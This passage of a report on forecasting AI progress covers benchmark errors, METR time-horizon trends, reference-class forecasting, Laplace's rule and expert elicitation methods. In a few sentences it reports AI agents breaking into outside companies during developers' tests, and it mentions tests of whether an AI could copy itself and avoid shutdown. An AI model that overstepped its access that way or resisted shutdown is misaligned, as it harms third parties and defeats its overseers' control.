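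An outsider predicting time horizons from compute must therefore fit a curve to seven points. The missing models include the newest ones from companies that disclose little, which means they are not a random selection. Costa chose the 62 models himself and did not try to list every release, so the exact proportions could differ in a larger sample.

### Faulty and changing tests

A forecast can also miss because the benchmark is flawed. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, that examined 138 problems models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about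 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training, as OpenAI found some models had.

Faulty problems might explain why the best score at the end of 2025 fell short of the AI Digest forecast. Epoch AI doubted this explanation because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but OpenAI's audit makes it more plausible.

Benchmarks change too. In July 2025, halfway through the year that respondents were forecasting, OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live web pages, which can change. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. Todd's comparison of his forecast with the 94% score in September probably spans both versions, so some of the apparent progress may come from the corrections.

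Costa measured how much a new version of a test can distort a trend. METR revised its time-horizon test in January 2026, and seven models had results from both versions. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series without adjusting them could mistake the change of test for faster progress. With only seven models, the true increase could be anywhere from about 2-fold to 2.6-fold.

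Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task and manages its memory and tools. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results from the same day in September on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI. A forecast of 80% would have been about 17 points too high for the first harness and 20 points too low for the second. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between models, but the second may better show what the model can do with the right software.

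OpenAI's o3 also had two scores on FrontierMath. Respondents saw the 24% from OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's best result for the model was 18.7%. The forecasts were then judged against a final score from Epoch AI's tests, although respondents had started from OpenAI's figure.

### Which of these errors can forecasters correct?

Forecasters can fix several of these problems themselves. They can work in log-odds, estimate the reliability of each step before predicting a long task, and look up the latest figures on the day they answer. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he stopped misreading low scores and accepted the faster trend, which he had done by the end of 2025. Both corrections were simple, though the evidence that they helped is his own assessment of a handful of forecasts.

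The people who write the questions can do more about measurement. They can specify the benchmark version, the harness and who will run the test. When a benchmark changes, its makers can run older models on the new version, though Costa estimates they would need around 23 to 31 models to detect a 10% distortion reliably. Few benchmarks have results for that many models on both versions.

Better methods help less when the pace of progress changes or abilities appear suddenly. If the pace changes, a forecaster can give some weight to both the old trend and the new one and adjust as results arrive, but the first few months of data will be ambiguous however carefully she analyses them. Tests on smaller models can reveal some sudden abilities early, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance as a challenge, even with carefully chosen metrics. If luck in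 training also matters, nobody can be sure what a particular model will be able to do until it has been trained.

No forecasting method could have given the date of the first reasoning model or the size of its effect, because both depended on unfinished research. Forecasters can only allow for such discoveries by using wider intervals. But AI companies already have other information that they keep private, such as their training compute and the scores of unreleased models, and publishing it would probably improve outsiders' forecasts at once.

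## Do base rates and trend lines beat expert judgement?

A forecaster can predict AI progress without a theory of how AI improves, by looking up how similar cases turned out or by continuing a line through past results. Both methods keep her from relying entirely on whichever case she knows best. But she still has to decide which cases are similar, or which part of the line to continue, and reasonable people can decide differently.

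### Forecasting from a reference class

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a new course for Israeli high schools. The members estimated how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said about 40% had given up, and he couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate of 30 months or less. The team finished after eight years.

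The expert had first taken the inside view, which means thinking about the project itself and the steps ahead. A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to serve as a guide. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in that class. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that neglecting such information was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting.

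Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned their advice into a procedure called reference-class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics and similar enough to the new project.
2. Collect their outcomes, such as the percentage by which each exceeded its budget, and put them in order.
3. Place the new project in this distribution. A client who accepts a 20% risk of overspending needs an allowance that would have been enough for 80% of the past projects.
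4. Adjust the result only if there is firm evidence that the new project differs from the old ones.

In the version that *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes, the forecaster also makes an estimate of her own and then corrects it. Kahneman and Tversky's correction moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

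Suppose similar projects overran by 40% on average, a team expects an overrun of 10%, and the correlation r between past estimates and outcomes is 0.3. The corrected forecast is 40 + 0.3 × (10 − 40), or 31%. If past estimates had no relation to outcomes, r would be zero and the forecast would be the 40% average.

Flyvbjerg's example of the first practical use is a tram line planned in Edinburgh in 2004. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, which made about £320 million. The consultants Ove Arup reviewed this figure for the Scottish Parliament, using British government data on past rail projects. Half of those projects had overrun by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. So the budget had to be:

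- for a 50% chance of staying within it: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
- for an 80% chance: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

The promoters' 25% allowance would have been too small for most past rail projects. Arup thought even its own figures were probably low, because the data measured overruns from the final decision to build, and the tram line had not reached that stage.

### Does it reduce overruns?

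The British government began requiring such adjustments in 2003. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change. They overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% in an earlier government study of 50 public projects. The government had aimed for half of its projects to stay within budget, and 62% did.

The method does not make a tram line cheaper to build. A line that costs £140 million overruns by 40% if planners budget £100 million and doesn't overrun if they budget £140 million, but taxpayers pay the same either way. The more accurate figure is still useful because ministers can turn the project down, though it can do harm if contractors treat the larger budget as money to spend.

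The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the improvement. The earlier study covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 were road projects, which tend to overrun less. In Flyvbjerg's international data, roads overran by 20% on average and railways by 45%. A fall from about 20% to 5% may be a fairer comparison. Park also left out cancelled projects, which include many of the worst.

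Park compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had not used reference classes. American rules called for a 70% chance of staying within budget, but only 53% of the American projects did. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70% standard, British projects came in 5% under budget on average and American ones 8% over. The difference was statistically significant for all projects together, but not for roads alone (p = 0.085). Individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, so the method is more reliable for forecasting average costs than the cost of a single project.

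*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results. For example, the method improved early cost estimates for public buildings in Turkey, though simple regression did better once the designs were finished. It offered no clear benefit for Icelandic transport projects, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already good. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have stopped some bad dams, but also some worth building. Park points out that earlier tests mostly applied the method to finished projects, whose promoters could no longer respond to it.

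Flyvbjerg expected the method to help little when promoters deliberately understate costs to win funding, because they don't want an accurate forecast. Kahneman told Park that it should help even then, provided an independent agency checks the figures. The British results support Kahneman's view, though they can't show how many of the earlier errors were dishonest.

### Which class is the right one?

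The main difficulty with base rates is the reference-class problem, which the philosopher John Venn described in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. A doctor with an English patient who has tuberculosis will give opposite advice depending on which class he uses.

For the Edinburgh tram line, the British government's data give these budgets:

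| Class | 50% chance of staying within budget | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | £293 million | £337 million |
| Bridges and tunnels | £314 million | £395 million |
| Rail | £357 million | £400 million |

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) found that in 2005 the planners of Edinburgh's tram had classed it as "standard civil engineering", although rail looks like the obvious class. The planners argued that the alternative, a class of unusual projects, did not reflect Britain's 40 years of experience with light rail. But the class they chose contained only three projects, all of them roads.

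Three cases are far too few. If a fourth project is like the other three, it has a one in four chance of turning out worse than all of them. The government's rail data covered 46 projects, and another similar project would have about a 2% chance of turning out worse than all 46.

The standard class had a starting adjustment of 44%, which the planners cut to 24% because they believed they were managing the risks well. By the final business case in 2007, they had dropped the adjustment and relied on their own risk analysis. They thought a 15% allowance gave them a 90% chance of staying within budget, but past rail projects would have needed almost 70% for the same chance. The tram ended up 52% over budget after inflation, which was not extreme for a railway. Flyvbjerg and Budzier thought the planners' untested faith in their own risk management was a worse mistake than their choice of class.

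A narrower reference class is not always better. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching more features made forecasts more accurate but left fewer cases, which made the results less reliable. Statistical tests can help forecasters decide how narrow the class should be. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that light rail overran much as other railways did, so a forecaster who used only light rail would throw away useful data.

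The possible reference classes for AI differ much more than roads and railways do. A forecaster estimating how soon AI will affect the economy could class it with electricity, which took decades to raise factory productivity, or with online software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Both classes are defensible, and forecasters can't test statistically which one fits better until AI's own effects are known.

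### Sudden jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, used a reference class to ask whether AI might suddenly leap ahead of its past trend. In a 2020 study, Katja Grace and her colleagues collected the histories of 38 technological trends, such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented. For instance, if a record had been rising by 2 metres a year and then rose by 50 metres at once, that was a 25-year jump.

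A study of historical technology trends found ten events that clearly produced a jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in at least one trend, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. The bomb increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but the study found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar. Whether a technology shows a jump can therefore depend on what the forecaster measures.

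About a third of the trends had at least one jump of more than 100 years, and just over half had a jump of some kind. These shares are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that they or others suspected had jumps.

The study's base rate for AI depends on whether a forecaster counts by year or by new record. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump in any year, but 1.4% of new records were large jumps. If an AI benchmark has ten new records in a year, the chance of a large jump that year is 0.1% using the first rate and 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%, using the second.

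The definition of a jump also works poorly for AI. If a quantity doubles every four months, a 100-year jump would be 300 doublings at once. Even a ten-year jump would be 30 doublings, roughly a billionfold increase. AI could surprise every forecaster without meeting that standard. The study is good evidence that large jumps happen and are unusual, but its rates don't give the probability of a surprising AI result next year.

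### Seventy years without success

Some events have never happened, so their base rate is zero, which would be a reckless forecast. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it will occur in the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely at the start and then updating on the results.

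AI research got its name at a summer workshop in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, there have been 70 failures and no successes. The chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of failing for ten more years is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

so the chance of success within ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

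Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy refined this rule in a 2021 report. He objected that Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year, and nobody should have believed in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not by 1957. In his version, the chance for the next year after n failures is

1/(1/f + n)

where f is the chance of success in the first year. If f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. To choose a better value, Davidson looked at how often researchers reach other ambitious goals, such as proving famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on about 1/300, and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable.

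| Chance in the first year | Chance for the next year, after 70 failures | Chance for the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The table counts every year as an equal trial. But AI developers used far more computing power in 2025 than in 1960, so Davidson also counted trials by compute. A simple version treats each tenfold increase in the compute used for the largest training run as one trial. Roughly 21 such increases have occurred since the late 1950s. If compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the next ten years will bring six more. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of success during those six is 6/28, or 21%, compared with 12% when counting by year.

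Counting by compute instead of years raises the chance because ten years add only a seventh to the time researchers have spent on AI, while six tenfold increases add two-sevenths to the growth in compute. If compute only doubles each year, it will grow tenfold three times in ten years, and the chance falls back to 12%. A forecaster who counts by compute must therefore also predict how much companies will spend. Davidson's own central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 4% when he counted years, and about 8% after he weighed several ways of counting.

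None of these calculations uses evidence about what AI can do. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 2.8% chance for the year after 1990 and only 1.4% for the year after 2026, because 36 more years have passed without success. Most people would think AI's progress since 1990 had made AGI more likely. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for forecasters to adjust for such evidence. How far to adjust is a matter of judgement, and the adjustment can easily matter more than the starting point.

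### Is there a class for AI catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. They think extinction caused by AI has neither a suitable reference class nor a well-tested theory, so the estimates express only what people feel. By contrast, insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with counts of craters and known objects.

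They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to many events whose real chance is one in a million. Each event that doesn't happen adds only 0.0001 to her Brier score total, so her record looks excellent even though she overstates the risks by a factor of 10,000. Exposing the mistake would take a great many questions.

One reply is that governments that do nothing because nobody can estimate a risk are acting as though it were small. In an essay published earlier in 2024, Alexander, who graded the AI Impacts surveys, defended giving probabilities for events without a clear reference class. He pointed out that some people who do this for one-off political and technological events turn out to be well calibrated.

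Others would divide the catastrophe into steps and look for a record of each. Such records now exist for some steps. For example, Anthropic found three break-ins in its test runs, or about one in 47,000 runs. This base rate is useful for planning tests, though it may change quickly as models improve.

Dividing the problem into steps still leaves the hardest step to estimate. If that step could have any probability from 0.01% to 10%, the estimate for the whole sequence varies a thousandfold, even if the other steps are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that no base rate can settle the chance of extinction. Their argument is weaker against estimates for smaller harms, because there are records of past cases.

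### A test of METR's trend line

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by continuing a fitted line or curve. The best-known line in AI follows the time horizon, which METR calculates in three steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of software tasks, and METR records how long each one takes.
2. A model attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time.
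3. METR plots this 50% horizon against each model's release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after the earlier model. The forecast for that date is

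60 × 2^(346/d) minutes

where d is the doubling time in days.

| Doubling time | Forecast for February 2026 | Compared with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 190 minutes | 3.8 times too low |
| 4 months | 430 minutes | 1.7 times too low |
| 89 days | 890 minutes | 1.2 times too high |
| **Measured** | **719 minutes** | |

The fastest line came closest, but it was the least useful as a forecast. METR published its 89-day figure in January 2026, near the end of the period, and had fitted it partly to models released during that period. Only the seven-month rate was METR's main published estimate near the start. Someone who used it in March 2025 would have forecast about three hours. The result was 12 hours, which the seven-month line reaches more than a year later.

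METR also changed its test during the period. Costa found that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The rise from 60 to 719 minutes is 3.6 doublings, but on the old test it would have been about three, or one every 116 days. That is close to the four-month line, so the change of test alone could determine which line looks right. Costa had only seven models to compare, so the doubling time on the old test could be anywhere from about 99 to 134 days, which is still much shorter than seven months.

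Trend projections also diverge quickly when the assumed doubling time changes. In its first report, METR projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting again from 719 minutes, reaching that horizon takes 3.8 doublings. That would happen around April 2028 with the seven-month doubling time, in May 2027 with the four-month one, or in January 2027 with the 89-day one. All three dates are earlier than METR's original range.

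Much of the evidence for these trend lines comes from METR, the source of 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit of AI progress. If METR's tasks differ systematically from ordinary work, all 52 measurements share the same error.

### When does a line beat judgement?

A trend line has an advantage over expert judgement when people have measured the same quantity many times and it changes at a steady rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that even the groups' median forecasts in the 2022 tournament did not beat an algorithm that continued the existing trend. People often do worse than a trend line because they expect, without any particular reason, that a fast trend will slow down.

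It's less clear that a trend line beats a forecaster who already knows about it. In spring 2026 the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, gives the same figure if extended from the day the survey opened. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their forecast was no more cautious than METR's original trend. They went wrong because that trend was too slow. Todd used judgement to choose a faster one, and his forecast was better.

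A trend line fails when the pace changes, as it probably did in 2024. A forecaster can react faster by fitting only the latest data, but then a few unusual models can change the slope, and small errors in the slope compound. Ho and colleagues fitted one line to the best models' ability up to late 2025 and extended it to October 2028. They converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper bound is more than 11 times the lower, and the interval assumes that progress continues at the same average pace.

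Trend lines also fail when a test becomes too easy. A line through benchmark scores must break before it reaches 100%. METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but its task set contains few very long tasks, and METR wrote in May 2026 that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow from 12 hours to that limit in less than two months, after which nobody can properly check the forecast.

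Ho and colleagues' combined scale partly solves the problem of tests reaching their maximum scores, because harder tests can still measure progress when easier ones no longer can. The scale also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But it still depends on someone writing harder tests in time.

Some events have no past measurements to extrapolate from. Before April 2026 there was no published record of AI agents breaking into outside companies during a developer's own tests, so forecasters had no trend in such attacks to extend. They could have inferred from the trend in cyber skills that such an attack was becoming feasible, but they could not have predicted when a test environment would be left open to the internet.

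AGI presents the same difficulty. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy extended trends in computing power, for which there was plenty of data. Its median date of around 2050 also depended on how much computing AGI would need. No trend could supply that figure, so Cotra had to assume it, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes. This assumption was harder to check than the trend in computing power.

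## Does structured elicitation reduce the errors?

When forecasters can't get a number from a trend or a reference class, they have to rely on judgement. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting judgements from several people and combining them. It replaces a meeting of experts, where the most senior or most talkative may sway the others and people dislike changing their minds in public.

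### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, devised the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, around 1950. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described its first use, which had been secret for a decade. Seven experts took the position of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. They were four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in how well structures withstand bombing. Their first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. By the last questionnaire, the range was 167 to 360.

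Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, set out a version with four questionnaires. It works roughly like this:

1. A facilitator puts the question to each expert separately. The experts don't learn who gave which answer.
2. The facilitator tells everyone the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
3. Experts outside that range either defend their answers or change them.
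4. Everyone sees the arguments and answers again. The median of the final answers becomes the group's forecast.

The bombing panel's highest answer was 100 times its lowest at the start and about twice its lowest at the end, but nobody could check whether the panel had converged on the right number. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that answers in later RAND experiments usually converged over the rounds, and that accuracy improved where he could check it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), also at RAND, advised people not to use Delphi until experiments had established it scientifically.

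Experiments mostly favour the Delphi method. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a simple average of people who never interacted, two in which they did worse, and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one, with one tie. But many of the subjects were students guessing facts such as the diameter of Jupiter, and the procedure varied so much that the studies hardly tested the same thing. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

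Much of the benefit seems to come from panelists seeing each other's reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panels only the average answer between rounds, others only the reasons behind the answers, and others nothing. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the rest, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. People who saw only averages changed their forecasts more and improved them less, which suggests that they were conforming. Many organisations that run a "Delphi" leave out the reasons because collecting them is tedious, so they may lose much of the benefit.

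Expertise matters too, though the evidence is slight. In a 1971 study that Rowe and Wright describe, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. Adding people makes less difference, as panels of 11 did no better than panels of five or seven.

Delphi can't supply a view that nobody on the panel holds. For the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives*, panelists rated between November 1970 and April 1971 how much priority the Soviet Union would give to improving various strategic forces over the next 5 to 15 years. Their backgrounds were diverse, but they all worked for the CIA, so if the agency as a whole misunderstood Soviet priorities, as it had a decade earlier during the missile gap, anonymous questionnaires would not have corrected the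 error.

### Cooke's method

Delphi usually gives every expert the same weight. In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft in the Netherlands, published a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. Each expert answers these along with the questions of interest, and the organiser already knows the test answers or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall in those bins.

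Cooke then calculates two scores. The calibration score starts from the sum

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each bin, and p is the share that should have. A larger sum means a worse fit. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit at least this badly by chance (statisticians get it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). The information score is

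Σ p ln(p/w)

where w is the share of the range of possible answers that each bin covers. It is higher when the expert's intervals are narrow. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

Suppose three experts answer 20 test questions, and their intervals always sit in the middle of the possible range. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect the four bins to contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers, respectively.

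| Expert | True answers in each bin | Share of range covered by 90% interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 40% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 97.5% |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10% | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0 |
| C | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 2.5% |

For expert A, the sum is 1.78, and a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least that badly 62% of the time. Expert B sounds the most knowledgeable, but half the true answers fell outside B's intervals, when only a tenth should have. Expert C's intervals always contained the answer because they covered most of the possible range, so they were of little use. An equal-weight average would have given B and C two-thirds of the total weight.

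The weights will look good on the questions that produced them, so a fairer test sets some questions aside. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke did this with 33 professional studies, using 80% of the test questions in each to set the weights and the rest to judge the result. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure that combines calibration and information. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. The advantage came from information. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had found no clear advantage for Cooke's weights in an earlier check on unseen questions.

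This trade is awkward for someone worried about surprise, because unexpected results are more likely to fall outside narrower intervals. The choice of test questions also affects which forecasters get more weight. In the 2022 tournament, an organiser could have favoured the domain experts by testing people on AI benchmarks, or the superforecasters by testing them on hydrogen prices. Because accuracy in that tournament was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, weighting by accuracy would probably have changed the group's risk estimates very little.

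### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament. They recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast events such as elections and border clashes, and randomly assigned them to different conditions to measure the effect of each part of their approach.

Some volunteers took an online course that lasted less than an hour and taught them to use base rates, average different estimates and avoid common biases. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years.

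**Teams.** Other forecasters worked in online teams that shared information and argued about forecasts. In the first year, team members were 23% more accurate on average than people working alone, according to *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with Dan Gardner.

**Selection.** After each year, the project put the top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Tetlock and Gardner write that superforecasters became about 50% more accurate in their first year on these teams. That gain reflects recognition and extra effort as well as good teammates. The selection did find real skill, because about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, whereas luck alone would have kept 2%. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times reports Mellers's finding that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters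 could 60 days ahead.

To combine the forecasts, the project's statisticians gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, then moved the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each finds a different clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both clues would square the 7-to-3 odds and reach 84%. In a comparison over 261 events, a simple average of forecasts was less accurate than the price in a prediction market, but team forecasts combined with all three adjustments were more accurate than the market.

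These are some of the best experiments in the social sciences on how to forecast, but nearly all the questions concerned politics and economics over a year or less. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold medal shows how much that limitation matters. Extremizing that forecast as in the example above would have cut it to about 0.06% and doubled the surprisal, from 5.4 bits to 10.8.

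### What averaging leaves behind

Extremizing works when people hold different pieces of evidence, and it backfires when they share a mistake. A short formula shows how much a shared mistake costs. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance v, and the errors of any two forecasters correlate at r. The variance of the average of n forecasts is the sum of n variances of v each and n(n − 1) covariances of rv each, divided by n². This simplifies to

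v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the first does not. The table gives the share of one person's error variance that remains.

| Correlation of errors | 1 forecaster | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 37% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 64% | 60% |

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 40%, and its typical size (the square root of the variance) by 22%. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.3 do better than any number whose errors correlate at 0.6. This is presumably why Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of 5 to 20 people with different kinds of knowledge over a larger one whose members all know the same things.

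Nobody has measured r well for AI forecasts, but it is probably high because forecasters read the same benchmark results and the same METR chart. In Todd's comparison, every group except company leaders underestimated the pace of progress. If their errors had been independent, more groups would probably have overestimated it. The superforecasters and domain experts both gave the Olympiad medal too low a probability, so averaging their forecasts couldn't correct the error. The average is 5.5%, or 4.2 bits of surprisal, which is better than the superforecasters' forecast but worse than the domain experts'.

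### How the wording moves the answer

People can also share an error because they all read the same question. AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked some researchers when AI would reach high-level machine intelligence, which covers all tasks, and asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The median answer was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out.

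An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The RAND report attributes the gap to full automation also requiring economic deployment, but the survey told both groups to consider only what was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Another possible explanation is that the second group had first given dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard job may have led them to give later dates. The two wordings produced medians 69 years apart, while the "all tasks" median moved by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

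Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question shifts these estimates by 10 to 15 years. A researcher can ask for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, or for the chance by a certain year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers, but answers to the second question imply later dates.

Estimates of very small probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* discuss a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. The odds version also gave examples of very rare events, which may have caused some of the drop. One of the institute's researchers thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.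 A commenter replied that even an effect a thousand times weaker would change the estimates a thousandfold.

An organiser can at least find out how much an answer depends on the question's wording by giving different versions to random halves of the panel. AI Impacts did this, which is the only reason we know about the 69-year gap. Most surveys use one wording, so readers can't tell what answers another would have produced.

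### Working with opponents

One remedy for a group whose members share too many assumptions is to bring in people who reject them. The 2022 tournament tried this on a large scale. The median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Few people changed their minds, despite the rewards for persuasion. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by then, and another would have liked to argue on a call. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

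The institute then tried a more intensive format, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance on what would count as evidence. It recruited 22 people, half of them very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and half sceptical. They read each other's arguments, talked in small groups, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

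The two groups' views hardly moved. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The best question they found was whether, by 2030, independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI could do severe harm, not simply about whether it is dangerous. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

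The collaboration established that evidence from the next few years is unlikely to settle the argument, which both sides might have wanted to know in advance, so calling it a failure would be too harsh. If neither side had misunderstood the other, there was no reason to expect discussion to bring their views closer, and a change in views alone would not have shown that anyone had become more accurate.

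Conditional trees take up the search for informative questions. An interviewer asks an expert which event by 2030 would most change her estimate of a long-run risk, then which later event would matter most if that one happened, and so on, building up branches. The organisers score each question by how far its answer would be expected to move the estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5%, gives some event a 10% chance, and would raise her estimate to 20% if it happened. For her numbers to be consistent, she must lower it to 3.3% if it doesn't. The expected movement is

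0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 3 percentage points

If an event would raise her estimate to 20% but had only a 1% chance of happening, learning whether it happened would move her estimate by 0.3 points on average, so a question about a dramatic event can still be a poor one to ask.

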